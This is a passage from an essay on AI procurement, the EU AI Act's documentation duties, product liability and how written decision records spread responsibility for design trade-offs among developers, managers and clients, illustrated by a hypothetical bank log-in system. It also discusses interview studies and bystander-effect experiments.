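Warnings often get lost after delivery. One of the CSIRO interviewees expected a model's users to lose sight of the nuances in its data and the assumptions behind its analysis, and felt that developers had very little control over this. Sanderson and colleagues suggest identifying the points where work passes from one group to another, because people may lose track of earlier decisions there. At the bank, the supplier's data scientists might tell the project manager that the voice check performs badly on noisy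 phone lines. The call-centre staff who deal with locked-out customers may never see the file, though they need this warning more than the project manager does.

The system may also change after the client accepts it. If the supplier replaces its neural network with a newer one, the bank's figures for false rejections describe a model it no longer uses. The US General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, has tried to deal with this in a new contract clause for AI. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency issued the clause for use ahead of formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*.

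Zava (2026) explains in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the clause combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and testing by the buyer. With notice alone, the bank would know when its old figures will stop applying, but with access and time to test, it could also find out whether it still gets the accuracy it gave up some privacy for. Zava recommends the structure to private buyers but warns them not to assume they have the agency's bargaining power.

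Suppliers have also obtained limits on what they must disclose. A June 2026 draft of the US clause exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Such an exemption protects a firm's legitimate secrets, but a broad one could also let the firm withhold the reasons for a trade-off that the client is supposed to accept.

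### When the two sides disagree

One CSIRO interviewee designed a system that made recommendations using criteria agreed with a client. The client then ignored the recommendations and used other criteria to decide. The interviewee accepted that the decision belonged to the client but did not want the client to misrepresent how it was made. A record of the agreed criteria would have let the developers show that the decision was not based on their system, though it would not have made the client follow those criteria.

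The record could also count against the developer. According to the bank's decision record, nobody had tested how well a one-time code would work. If an outside firm had written the record, the bank could not claim that the firm had hidden this gap, but it could ask why the firm recommended face images before running the test.

Proof that the client approved a choice does not settle who pays for its consequences. Under the Commission's clauses, the supplier must cover third-party claims that arise when the client's use of the system infringes data protection rights. If the bank had contracted on these terms, the supplier might have to pay for such claims over the face images even though the bank's own manager had approved the images. According to *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), parties can divide tasks and liability by contract, but they cannot contract out of a role that the law assigns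 to one of them.

IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* suggests that the clauses can help private companies show that they checked their suppliers and can reduce the risk of litigation. This is a plausible expectation, but none of the interview studies compared disputes in well-documented projects with those in other projects.

### What a client must understand before signing off

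A client's sign-off means less when the client doesn't understand what it is approving. In the Finnish companies that Hartikainen and colleagues studied, clients often decided without much understanding. Ten of the 12 interviewees described clients as strongly involved. Developers made suggestions and the client chose, but nine interviewees said communication gaps were a recurring problem because clients knew little about AI or had unrealistic ideas of it. Hartikainen and colleagues conclude that these clients "implicitly take responsibility" for consequences such as unfairness. If a client doesn't realise this, the development company's values may end up shaping the system.

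It seems doubtful that anyone can take on responsibility in this way without knowing it. If a developer tells a client only that face images improve accuracy, and the client approves their use, the client has authorised the work and may have to pay for it. But the client did not knowingly accept the loss of privacy, and the developer who failed to mention it bears much of the blame for that loss.

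The bank's manager does not have to understand how a neural network learns. The manager does need to know what the bank would gain and lose compared with the next best option, in terms that relate to customers. Suppose that the system handles a million log-in attempts a month, 1,000 of them by impostors. Voice alone rejects 1% of real customers' attempts and admits 5% of impostors' attempts, and adding face images halves both rates. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic shows how much depends on the presentation:

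| Per month | Voice alone | Voice and face |
|---|---|---|
| Real customers' attempts rejected | 9,990 | 4,995 |
| Impostors' attempts admitted | 50 | 25 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.0% | 99.5% |

A manager who sees only the last row learns that an excellent system would become slightly better. The other rows show that the bank would store every participating customer's face to stop 25 more impostors and avoid about 5,000 failed log-ins a month. Some managers would approve this and others would not, but all would be weighing the actual trade-off. They should also know how the firm obtained the figures and whether it tested the system on customers like theirs.

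Suppliers often leave out this kind of information. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed AI FactSheets, forms in which US state and local governments ask suppliers 23 open questions. They also interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies. Of the 39 forms, 21 contained no performance results, although 18 of those named a performance measure. In another, the supplier claimed 90% accuracy based on internal testing, but a buyer cannot interpret that figure without knowing what the supplier tested. Suppliers were much better at describing what their systems were for.

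Many suppliers saw the forms as a chance to advertise, and they feared that competitors would read whatever they disclosed to a government. Some had built their products on another company's model and did not know how that company had trained it. Suppliers also used the forms to mark the limits of their responsibility, for example by stressing that performance depends on the customer's data. A confidential project record might well be franker than a public form, but a supplier would still be reluctant to write down weaknesses that could lose it the contract.

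Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the forms work better as the start of a conversation than as an evaluation. One city's privacy specialist recalled a supplier that gave an imperfect answer because it felt safe enough to try, and one supplier had found that sharing more with governments led to better opportunities. These accounts give some support to the claim that documentation improves relations with clients, but they are only a few people's impressions, and the benefit seems to come largely from the discussion around the document. Most of the Finnish interviewees similarly hoped to close the communication gap by making early prototypes and involving clients in testing. The bank's manager would probably learn more by trying to log in on a noisy street than by reading another page of explanation.

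It also matters when the client learns of a trade-off. One CSIRO interviewee pointed out that developers may be unable to rerun a project with different assumptions once the results depend on the original ones. A client who first hears about a trade-off at handover can then only accept the system as it is or reject months of work. The Australian template includes optional acceptance testing and a form for an acceptance certificate, and it makes terms unenforceable if the seller imposes them by having users click "I agree". By contrast, the Commission's clauses define delivery as the moment the supplier tells the client that the system meets the agreed conditions, and they leave the supplier to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The client sets the intended use and the required accuracy, but it could receive a complete file of trade-offs without having approved them.

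### People who are not the client

Even a well-informed client can accept a loss only on its own behalf. The bank may decide to risk its own money or reputation, but it cannot accept a risk for the customers whose faces the system processes. A job applicant screened by an AI filter is in an even weaker position, because the employer is both the client and the user, and the applicant may not know that the system exists.

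Developers can easily overlook these people. Of the 12 Finnish interviewees, 11 worked at companies that left users out of early testing. Three treated the client as the users' representative and talked about the client when the researchers asked about users. Five thought involving the client was enough. All the respondents to a survey in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) did consider it important to be able to communicate with end-users during a government contract. But end-users are often the client's employees, and a fraud analyst who likes the face check cannot speak for a customer it keeps rejecting.

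The Commission's clauses include some optional ways to reach the people affected. A public body can require the supplier to help explain individual decisions to those people, or to cooperate in assessing the system's effect on fundamental rights. It can also reserve the right to publish the technical documentation, including the trade-offs, in a register. If it leaves these options out, the people affected may never hear about a choice that the supplier and the client have documented thoroughly.

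The bank has a more direct solution, because customers who refuse the face check can use a one-time code. Those who agree to it can accept the loss of privacy for themselves, provided the bank tells them that it will store their face image and what a leak would mean.

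## What do laws and standards require to be written down, and of whom?

So far the bank has kept its decision record by choice or because a contract required it. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require some organisations to keep a similar file for high-risk systems. This apparently doesn't include a log-in system, because the Act's list of high-risk systems, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces, leaves out biometric systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be.

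Suppose the bank also builds a model that scores loan applicants. The list includes systems that assess creditworthiness, so the duties would apply to this model.

### The technical file

The Act makes the provider responsible for the file. The provider is the body that puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer is the body that uses it. A bank that builds a loan model for its own staff is both. It is still the provider if it pays an outside firm to build the model but puts it into service under the bank's name.

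The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents of the file. Point 2(b) is worded almost like the Commission's procurement clauses. The provider must explain its key design choices and assumptions, and record "decisions about any possible trade-off" regarding the technical solutions it adopted to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

Those requirements concern risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, transparency towards deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Suppose a neural network predicts repayment better than a simpler model but makes it harder for loan officers to see when they should overrule it. Accuracy and human oversight are both required, so the bank must record how it settled this trade-off.

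Other moral choices fall outside the trade-off clause. The bank might set the pass mark for a loan so high that it turns away many people who would have repaid, because one default costs it more than it earns from several good loans. This trades people's access to credit against the bank's profit, neither of which is a requirement for high-risk systems. If the pass mark shut out one ethnic group, the bank would have to deal with that as a risk to fundamental rights. Otherwise it would probably have to explain the pass mark only as a key design choice, and "to limit losses" might be enough. Like the procurement clauses, the law would not expressly require the bank to record rejected options, dissent or the names of those who decided.

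The annex requires signatures on test reports, but these do not fill this gap, because a data scientist who signs a report confirms what the test found, not that the bank was right to use the model.

### Who writes the file and who reads it

The people who make a trade-off may not be the ones who describe it. Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simplifying software compliance* that the file requires legal and technical knowledge, and few developers or lawyers have both. They propose that developers draft the file from their existing documents, automated tools look for gaps, and a legal expert review the result.

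*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) offers documentation templates divided by role. Data teams describe where the data came from, model teams cover training and performance, and application teams cover intended use and limitations. This division is sensible, but the bank's trade-off spans two teams. The model team knows how much accuracy the simpler model would lose, and the application team knows whether loan officers can challenge the neural network. Someone still has to combine this information and explain the choice.

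People outside the bank may never read the explanation. For most systems on the high-risk list, including loan models, the provider checks its own compliance before release. After release, according to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, the authorities can demand full access to the documentation and the training and testing data, as far as their work requires it. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and the other evidence has proved insufficient. For a bank's loan model, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor.

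National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality regulator, can obtain the documentation through that authority when their work requires it. Rejected applicants cannot obtain it, so they cannot read why the bank preferred one model to another, but they can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

*Article 18*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to keep the file available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The maker of a recruitment tool released in January 2028 would therefore keep its file until January 2038, when many of the tool's designers will probably have left. Banks keep the file with the records that financial services law already requires.

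A deployer that buys a system from someone else gets instructions for use instead of the technical file. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these include the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, foreseeable risks, measures for human oversight and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. The instructions resemble a model card. A lender could learn from them that the model is less accurate for young applicants, but not that the provider had rejected a version that treated those applicants better.

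Some deployers must write their own document. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that public bodies, private providers of public services and users of credit-scoring systems must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. In the assessment, they describe who will be affected, the specific risks, and what they will do if those risks occur.

### When the duties begin

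As of December 2026, the Act does not yet oblige any provider to keep this file. The duties for systems on the high-risk list were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it became law in July 2026. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

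The delay happened mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Providers that follow a harmonised standard, one written at the Commission's request and published in the EU's Official Journal, are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the first such standard, on quality management, had just come out and that the others were still in development.

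The Omnibus did not change the wording on trade-offs, although smaller companies will be able to supply the same information on a simplified form. It also clarified an exemption for existing systems. If the bank puts its loan model into service in November 2027, it will need a technical file only once it significantly changes the design. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private firm could therefore avoid the file for years by releasing a system early and not significantly changing its design, even if a redesign would make it fairer.

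### UK guidance, IEEE 7000 and ISO/IEC 42001

Three other documents deal with the same kind of record. The UK data protection regulator published its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* in 2020 and revised it in 2023. IEEE 7000 (2021) is a voluntary standard for building ethical values into a system's design. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a voluntary international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

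| Document | What the organisation records | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| UK guidance | How it identified and assessed trade-offs, why it adopted or rejected technical options, its priorities and reasons, and how the decision fits the level of risk it accepts | Someone independent, under a process with clear lines of accountability |
| IEEE 7000 | A "value register" containing the values at stake, their order of priority, and the design requirements that follow from them | Management, after consulting stakeholders, agrees the priorities |
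| ISO/IEC 42001 | An AI policy, risk assessments, plans for treating the risks, assessments of the effect on people and society, and design documentation | Designated managers approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk |

The UK guidance comes closest to the bank's decision record. It discusses the conflict between privacy and accuracy and warns organisations not to delegate such questions to data scientists or engineers. The guidance is not law, but UK and EU data protection law both require an impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk. Collecting images of customers' faces for a log-in system would very probably qualify. The bank might therefore have to write an assessment of its face images even though the AI Act does not list the system as high-risk.

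The UK regulator's template for these assessments has fields for who approved the safeguards and who accepted the remaining risk. It also has a field for the data protection officer's advice, and anyone who overrules that advice must explain why. In the bank's case, the privacy officer's preference for a one-time code would go there, followed by a manager's reasons for rejecting it.

IEEE 7000 starts before there is a design to assess. The project team asks stakeholders about the system's benefits and harms, its effect on people's character, and the duties it might affect. The team then traces each important value to specific requirements and records these links in a register. Privacy, for example, might lead to a requirement that the bank delete a customer's face image when the account closes. If an engineer later proposes dropping that requirement to save money, the register shows which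 value the change would harm.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the least specific about trade-offs. An outside auditor can certify that the bank assesses its risks and that managers approve the results, without judging whether the bank balanced accuracy and privacy correctly. The bank can also omit some of the standard's suggested controls if it justifies doing so. The standard is clear about approval, however, and the managers who accept the remaining risk are giving sign-off in the full sense if they have the power to refuse.

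### What remains for the individual

These duties fall mainly on organisations. A provider that neglects its duties under the AI Act can be fined up to €15 million or, for a large company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The bank would pay this fine, not the engineer who wrote a vague explanation of the loan model. But a self-employed developer who sells a high-risk system under their own name is the provider, so they could be fined personally.

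Employees still have duties to their employer. These vary by country, but generally include following lawful and reasonable instructions and working with reasonable care. An engineer could lose their job for falsifying a test report.

If an employee's carelessness harms an outsider, the employer usually has to pay compensation. In some countries, the employer can try to recover the money from the employee. The House of Lords allowed this against a lorry driver in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), but British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. German courts set the employee's share by degree of fault. The employee owes nothing for slight negligence and normally owes the whole loss for intentional harm. An engineer who made a defensible choice about a loan model would rarely have to pay for its consequences.

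Professional codes place more duties on individuals but are harder to enforce. Under the 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), computing professionals should evaluate systems thoroughly, including their risks, and report signs of danger. If their leaders do nothing, they may need to blow the whistle. Under an older code, which the ACM wrote with the IEEE Computer Society, software engineers should also record significant problems and the solutions they adopted, and accept full responsibility for their own work. But the ACM's most serious penalty is expulsion, and developers do not need to be members to find work.

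If a manager tells an engineer to leave an objection out of a decision record that no law requires, the instruction may well be lawful, even though following it would fit poorly with both codes. EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but a poor technical file for a loan model can't breach the relevant duties until they begin in December 2027.

### Evidence in product liability cases

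A record may also be used in court. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, treats software as a product. Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted* explains that the directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data they did not use for work. Discrimination, privacy infringements and purely financial losses do not qualify on their own. A customer whose face image leaks, or an applicant whom the loan model wrongly rejects, would therefore have to rely on other laws.

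The directive matters more for a product such as an app that recommends insulin doses. Suppose its developers chose a model that works better for adults but worse for children, and a child is injured. If the family asks and presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence it holds, which might include the decision record and test results for each age group. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

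If the firm fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the app was defective. The family must still prove the injury and, normally, that the defect caused it. The court will also presume causation if the app is shown to be defective and the injury is of a kind that typically results from such a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the family only has to show that a defect, its causal role, or both are likely. The firm can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with convincing tests.

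The law firm Freshfields notes that the directive does not define a failure to disclose, so it is unclear whether missing a deadline or handing over evidence in a form that is hard to understand would count. Freshfields expects some defendants to disclose more than they need to. Courts can also require evidence in an accessible form. Another law firm, CMS, takes this to mean that a manufacturer may have to prepare a clear summary even when doing so is against its interests.

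### Why firms may write less

The duty to disclose covers only evidence the firm has. If the app's developers never recorded considering a safer model for children, the firm has no record of it to disclose. The directive therefore gives firms good reason not to hide documents but much less reason to create them.

A frank record can be expensive. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave jury-eligible people in the United States hypothetical cases about a dangerous defect in a company's cars. They tended to punish the company more heavily if it had compared the cost of a repair with the value of the lives the repair would save. This is discouraging, since careful companies ought to make such comparisons. The result applies less directly to Europe, where juries seldom decide these cases and punitive damages are unusual.

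Google took such precautions over competition law. In his 2024 ruling on the company's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta criticised how far it had gone to avoid leaving a written record, including by training staff in what not to write. In a separate case brought by Epic Games, the judge told jurors in 2023 that they could infer that chats Google had failed to preserve would have counted against it. It would have been much harder to draw that inference about a spoken conversation.

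Firms can also send sensitive discussions through their lawyers. Taylor Wessing notes that courts applying the directive must protect documents covered by legal professional privilege, where a country recognises it. Using lawyers this way may keep the reasons for a trade-off out of court, but it may also hide them from engineers who later have to change the system.

A firm that writes nothing down also takes a legal risk. Liability under the directive does not depend on fault, so the firm behind the insulin app can be held liable even if nobody can prove that its developers knew about the danger to children. A dated record with good test results might be its best evidence that the app was not defective. The record can do the firm more harm in a negligence case, where a claimant can use it to show that the firm knew of a risk and went ahead anyway.

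The AI Act will make some of the record compulsory for high-risk systems, but a provider can still describe its reasons in very general terms. The bank has even more freedom with its decision record for the log-in system. A lawyer worried about litigation might let the bank keep the scores and the date but advise it to delete the privacy officer's objection and the admission that nobody had tested the one-time code.

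## How does a record move responsibility away from a single developer?

Even if the bank's lawyer removes the privacy officer's objection, the record will still name the data science lead, who recommended the face images, and the head of digital banking, who approved them. After a leak, the record of that approval could matter a great deal to the data science lead, because without it colleagues might remember only that the face check was the lead's idea.

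A record can shift responsibility to a manager who approves the choice, a team that discusses it, a client who accepts it, or the people who later maintain or use the system. This may change how responsible the developer feels, whom other people blame, and who is liable. These effects don't always occur together. For instance, a manager's signature might make a developer feel less responsible without changing who is liable.

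### Why developers should not decide alone

One argument for sharing responsibility is that many of these choices were never the developer's to make. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues, 2020) divides the ethical questions about a product among four levels, using the example of a robot that cares for elderly people. Society and its lawmakers decide whether robots should do this work. A company's management decides whether to build one and how to make money from it. A project team decides what the robot should be able to do, such as whether it will only assist human carers. Developers then decide how to build those features. Their choices can still matter morally. For example, they may find a way for the robot to use video without storing any of it.

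At the bank, the law limits the use of biometric data, and managers decide whether losses from fraud justify collecting face images. The project team sets the accuracy the log-in system needs, and engineers work out how to encrypt the images and when to delete them. An engineer who adds face images only because they improve the test results has made the managers' decision for them, perhaps without realising it.

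Developers also lack preparation for such decisions because, as Gogoll and colleagues point out, software engineers usually have no specific education in ethics. But an engineer who realises that others may have overlooked a major ethical issue still has a duty to check, they argue, even when the issue is above the engineer's own level. For example, if nobody in management has thought about what a leak would do to customers, the engineer should ask about it.

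Handing the problem to a company procedure isn't enough. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), which draws on practitioners' accounts of their organisations, describes some company-wide processes that took over work from individuals but did not fit the aims of responsible AI well. Similarly, the bank could require three approvals for every model without asking any approver whether the model needs customers' faces.

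### Where developers place responsibility

Developers pass responsibility to others whether or not anyone keeps a record. In *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 people who worked on AI in Australia, seven each from companies, the public sector and universities. The participants' projects included government chatbots, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Orr and Davis left ethics undefined to learn how the participants understood it.

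All the participants considered ethics a critical part of their work, but they assigned much of the responsibility for it elsewhere:

| Where they placed responsibility | Examples from the interviews |
|---|---|
| The law | A public-sector participant said organisations always focus on whether they will break the law, while the question of ethics is too vague to do more than think about. |
| Employers | One participant relied on the company's ethical motto but could not remember it. A weapons developer worked within just war theory, which the employer had adopted. |
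| Clients, including senior executives and research funders | One participant advised clients and refused to do anything illegal for them, but left the final decision to them. |
| Users | One participant compared the work to making a gun that a soldier later fires. |
| Machines | Participants said that systems which learn can develop in ways their designers did not foresee. |

The participants held themselves partly responsible, though they saw this responsibility as constrained. Clients and managers told them what to achieve but seldom how, so they had to make technical decisions that nobody above them could check. One worried that developers often make trade-offs naively, based on their own experience, without understanding what these mean for other people. This concern is a good reason to involve others before deciding on a trade-off.

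Orr and Davis attribute the pattern to clients having more power and developers having more technical knowledge. A private-sector participant told them, "Accountability doesn't come up in any of our client discussions", and explained that clients don't understand the algorithms well enough to raise it. A client therefore can't easily question the technical choices, and the developer may not feel entitled to question the client's aims. The bank's choice needs both the knowledge of how much face images improve accuracy and the authority to give up customers' privacy for that improvement.

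The study includes only developers who agreed to an interview, and no clients or users. It therefore shows where these developers placed responsibility, but not whether anyone accepted it.

The findings are more mixed in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, for which Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans conducted 30 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Asked about harms such as bias, participants most often blamed the data. One, who sold AI tools, said in 2021 that people build "bits on bits on bits on bits", so nobody fully understands the process or is accountable for all of it. In 2023, the same participant said that a computer is only as biased as its data.

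Some developers disagreed. One thought that only developers know enough about how the data reaches the model to remove its bias, and another told fellow developers to stop using bad data as an excuse. A third, whose company was offered a government project to automate a university's scholarship decisions, said they had blocked the idea and tried to convince the government it was a bad one. Only 13 people took part in both years, so the study can't establish how developers' views changed over time. It does show that developers often pass responsibility on, but not always.

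### How modular work narrows responsibility

The way developers divide their work helps explain why they look to others to take responsibility. Programmers usually build large systems from modules, parts that other people can use without knowing their inner workings. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but they nearly always thought that dealing with it was someone else's job, usually outside their own team.

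One developer had built a machine translation demonstration from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because other people had written it. He also did not expect anyone to check the demonstration for bias, since its audience cared mainly about speed and accuracy. He thought that any engineer who used it later would know about bias, and that final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service.

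Each of these assumptions is understandable, but together they could leave nobody checking the translations. Widder and Nafus add that he seemed to be stating facts as he saw them, not making excuses. The same thing could happen at the bank if one engineer supplies the face-matching model, another sets up the storage and a third builds the app. All three could do their jobs well without asking whether the bank should collect the images.

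### Up to a manager

When the head of digital banking signs the record, the data science lead can reasonably feel less responsible for the decision to favour accuracy, because the manager approved it and could have refused. Other people can also direct their criticism to the right person. For example, the risk committee can ask the manager why accuracy received a weight of 0.7, and ask the data science lead whether the scores were sound and why nobody had tested the one-time code.

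The signature has much less effect on liability to customers, which the bank normally bears anyway. The record is more likely to help the data science lead in a disciplinary hearing, where the bank has to decide which of its staff did something wrong.

Without a record, developers may not know who has the authority to decide. One engineer in Widder and Nafus's study learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the executives but wished he could have taken part in the decision. Another engineer, who was building body-scanning technology, had to complete an ethics assessment. Some questions concerned the wider product and business, and he felt that answering them would overstep his authority. If the form had named someone responsible for those questions, he could have passed them on.

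### Across to a team

A team that shares responsibility for a choice may also find a better option. Gogoll and colleagues imagine developers asked to keep birds off a property. One who has worked in construction suggests spikes, a former falconer suggests a falcon, a sound engineer suggests high-pitched noise, and an environmental activist suggests moving the birds elsewhere. At the bank, the privacy officer contributed the one-time code, which the data science lead might never have considered.

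Team discussion can make developers feel more responsible as well as less. The engineer working on body scanning told Widder and Nafus that his colleagues had scanned their own bodies and shared very personal reactions. He attributed these discussions to trust within the team, not to anything the company had done. He felt a strong duty to the colleagues who had stood in for users.

The effect on blame depends on how detailed the record is. If it lists only who attended the meeting, an outsider might blame the privacy officer and the data science lead equally for the face images. A note of what each person recommended would prevent this mistake. Liability to customers probably wouldn't change, because everyone in the meeting works for the same bank.

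### Out to a client

If an outside firm builds the system, its developers may feel that the choice belongs to the bank, as Orr and Davis's participants often did. A signed record gives them a better reason to think so. Others can fairly blame the bank for accepting the loss of privacy, provided the firm explained it and described the alternatives. The developers are still responsible for the quality of that explanation.

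Liability still depends mainly on the contract and the law, so a developer who feels safe because the client has signed may be wrong about their employer's legal position.

### Forward to later developers and users

The bank will probably need other engineers to maintain the system and call-centre staff to help people who can't log in. The original developers may feel that their responsibility ended when they handed the system over. In the five-company study from 2019, the interviewees went further and left final responsibility with users.

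Passing on responsibility is fair only if the people who take over know about the problem and can do something about it. If the call-centre manager ignored a written warning that the voice check works badly on noisy phone lines, customers could reasonably blame that manager for some of the resulting lockouts, but not a call-centre worker who never saw the warning or had no other way to let them in.

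In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) observe that AI systems increasingly combine models, data and tools from several firms, often with little documentation of what depends on what. They list dispersed responsibility among the ways these supply chains cause harm.

A regulated business that uses AI may bear most of the legal responsibility for a risk even when its suppliers created it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the business may not know about such a risk. A supplier may keep the information confidential or not realise it has created a risk, or the risk may come from how several suppliers' technologies interact and appear only once the business uses the system. A decision record can help with the first problem, but it can't include risks the supplier hasn't noticed.

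The paper proposes that regulators keep the user primarily responsible but take more account of each supplier's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. A record would be useful evidence of all four. But just giving the record to the bank would not transfer the supplier's legal duties.

Developers might also use a record to argue that nobody is to blame. One academic in Orr and Davis's study imagined having to explain a fatal error by a medical system. The developers would describe their safety analysis and say they had missed the fault because the system was so complicated, not because they were negligent. This might be true, but a record of a thorough process doesn't prove that the process was good enough. An investigator should ask whether a competent team would have found the fault.

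### What bystander experiments can explain

Sharing a decision may make each person less likely to speak up about a problem. Diffusion of responsibility means that several people share responsibility for one outcome, often so that each feels or is held less responsible. The best-known experiment on it is in Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Newspapers had reported that 38 people watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York without helping, though later researchers have questioned this account. Darley and Latané suspected that people might fail to act more because of the number of witnesses than because of indifference.

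The researchers put each student alone in a room, supposedly to discuss personal problems with other students over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, becoming incoherent and asking for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what anyone else was doing. They measured how long the student took to leave the room and report the emergency.

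The main comparison involved 52 women. Some thought that they alone could hear the victim, while others thought that one or four more people were listening:

| Group size, including the victim | Women tested | Reported the seizure before the victim's voice stopped | Average time to respond | Calculated chance that at least one bystander would report it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
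| 3 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 6 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column applies a formula from the paper, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, to the reporting rates, where p is the chance that one bystander will act, n is the number of bystanders, and the bystanders are assumed to act independently. In the largest group this gives 1 − (0.69)⁵, or about 84%. Each person can therefore become much less likely to help while the victim's chance of eventually getting help hardly changes. But Darley and Latané calculated that during the first minute the victim had a considerably better chance of getting help with one or two bystanders than with five.

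Many of the students who did nothing had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Students who believed that others were listening said this had not affected their behaviour, although the results suggest that it had. People who approve a decision record might similarly fail to notice how much the other names on it reassure them.

Later research confirmed the effect. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. The effect was weaker in dangerous situations and when the bystanders were not strangers.

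In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and someone was more likely to help when more people were present. The study measured whether anyone helped, not how likely each individual was to help, so it doesn't refute Darley and Latané's laboratory findings.

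People's sense of responsibility can also change more than their intentions do. *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, a Spanish study, asked 1,558 people about an imagined case of violence. Those who read that there were other witnesses rated the bystander's responsibility at 5.14 on average, compared with 5.45 among those who read about a single witness. The two groups were almost equally willing to call the police, at 5.91 and 6.01, and that difference could be due to chance. People may act differently in a real emergency than they say they would in an imagined one.

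These experiments are only a loose guide to decision records. Darley and Latané's students were anonymous, could not talk to each other, had no assigned role and had to act within minutes. The bank's staff know each other and can discuss the face images for weeks, and the record can give each of them a task. These differences should weaken the effect. Some staff may also have good reason to leave a question to others. Any student could report a seizure, but a marketing manager who doesn't check the encryption is probably right to rely on a security engineer.

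The closest parallel is a draft record emailed to ten colleagues with a request for comments. Each may assume that someone else has considered what happens after a leak. The bank is much better protected if the record instead makes the security engineer responsible for checking this by Friday, because the engineer is then more like the student who believed that nobody else could hear.

### When a record pins responsibility on one person

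Documentation can also leave a single person exposed, often someone with little power. Widder and Nafus found that engineers often treated ethics work as low-status and passed it to contractors. On one team, a contractor wrote the first model card. A woman on another project felt stuck with pre-release administrative steps that nobody else wanted to do. One engineer had to answer a privacy questionnaire about data storage security, although this depended on IT staff outside his team.

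Widder and Nafus do not report that anyone later blamed these people for a harmful system, but it could happen. Suppose the bank's managers choose face images in a meeting and ask a contractor to complete the record afterwards. The contractor signs as its author and writes that "the most accurate option was selected". After a leak, the contractor's name is the only one in the file, although the managers made the choice.

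A record written in the passive voice hides who made a choice. Widder and Nafus noticed that their participants often used the passive voice for decisions they could have made differently. Nygard's active "We will" is better, but a reader still needs to know who "we" are.

Whether a record shares responsibility fairly depends on who is named in it, who could have refused, and who keeps the file:

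| | Responsibility shared fairly | Responsibility pinned on one person |
|---|---|---|
| Who is named | The head of digital banking, the data science lead and the privacy officer, each with a description of what they did | The contractor who completed the form |
| Who could refuse | The head of digital banking, before the system went live | Nobody named in the record |
| Who keeps the file | The internal audit team, which preserves every version and gives access to the people named | The manager who wanted the face images and can edit the file |

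The power to refuse matters most, because without it the contractor's signature doesn't count as sign-off. Adding nine more people who can't refuse either would make the contractor look less isolated, but it wouldn't identify who decided. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how accountability can become so diluted among roles, teams and levels of management that nobody answers for a harmful outcome. The bank can avoid this by naming one person who approves the decision and separately listing those who advised, tested or objected. Whether each of them deserves less blame because others took part is a separate moral question.

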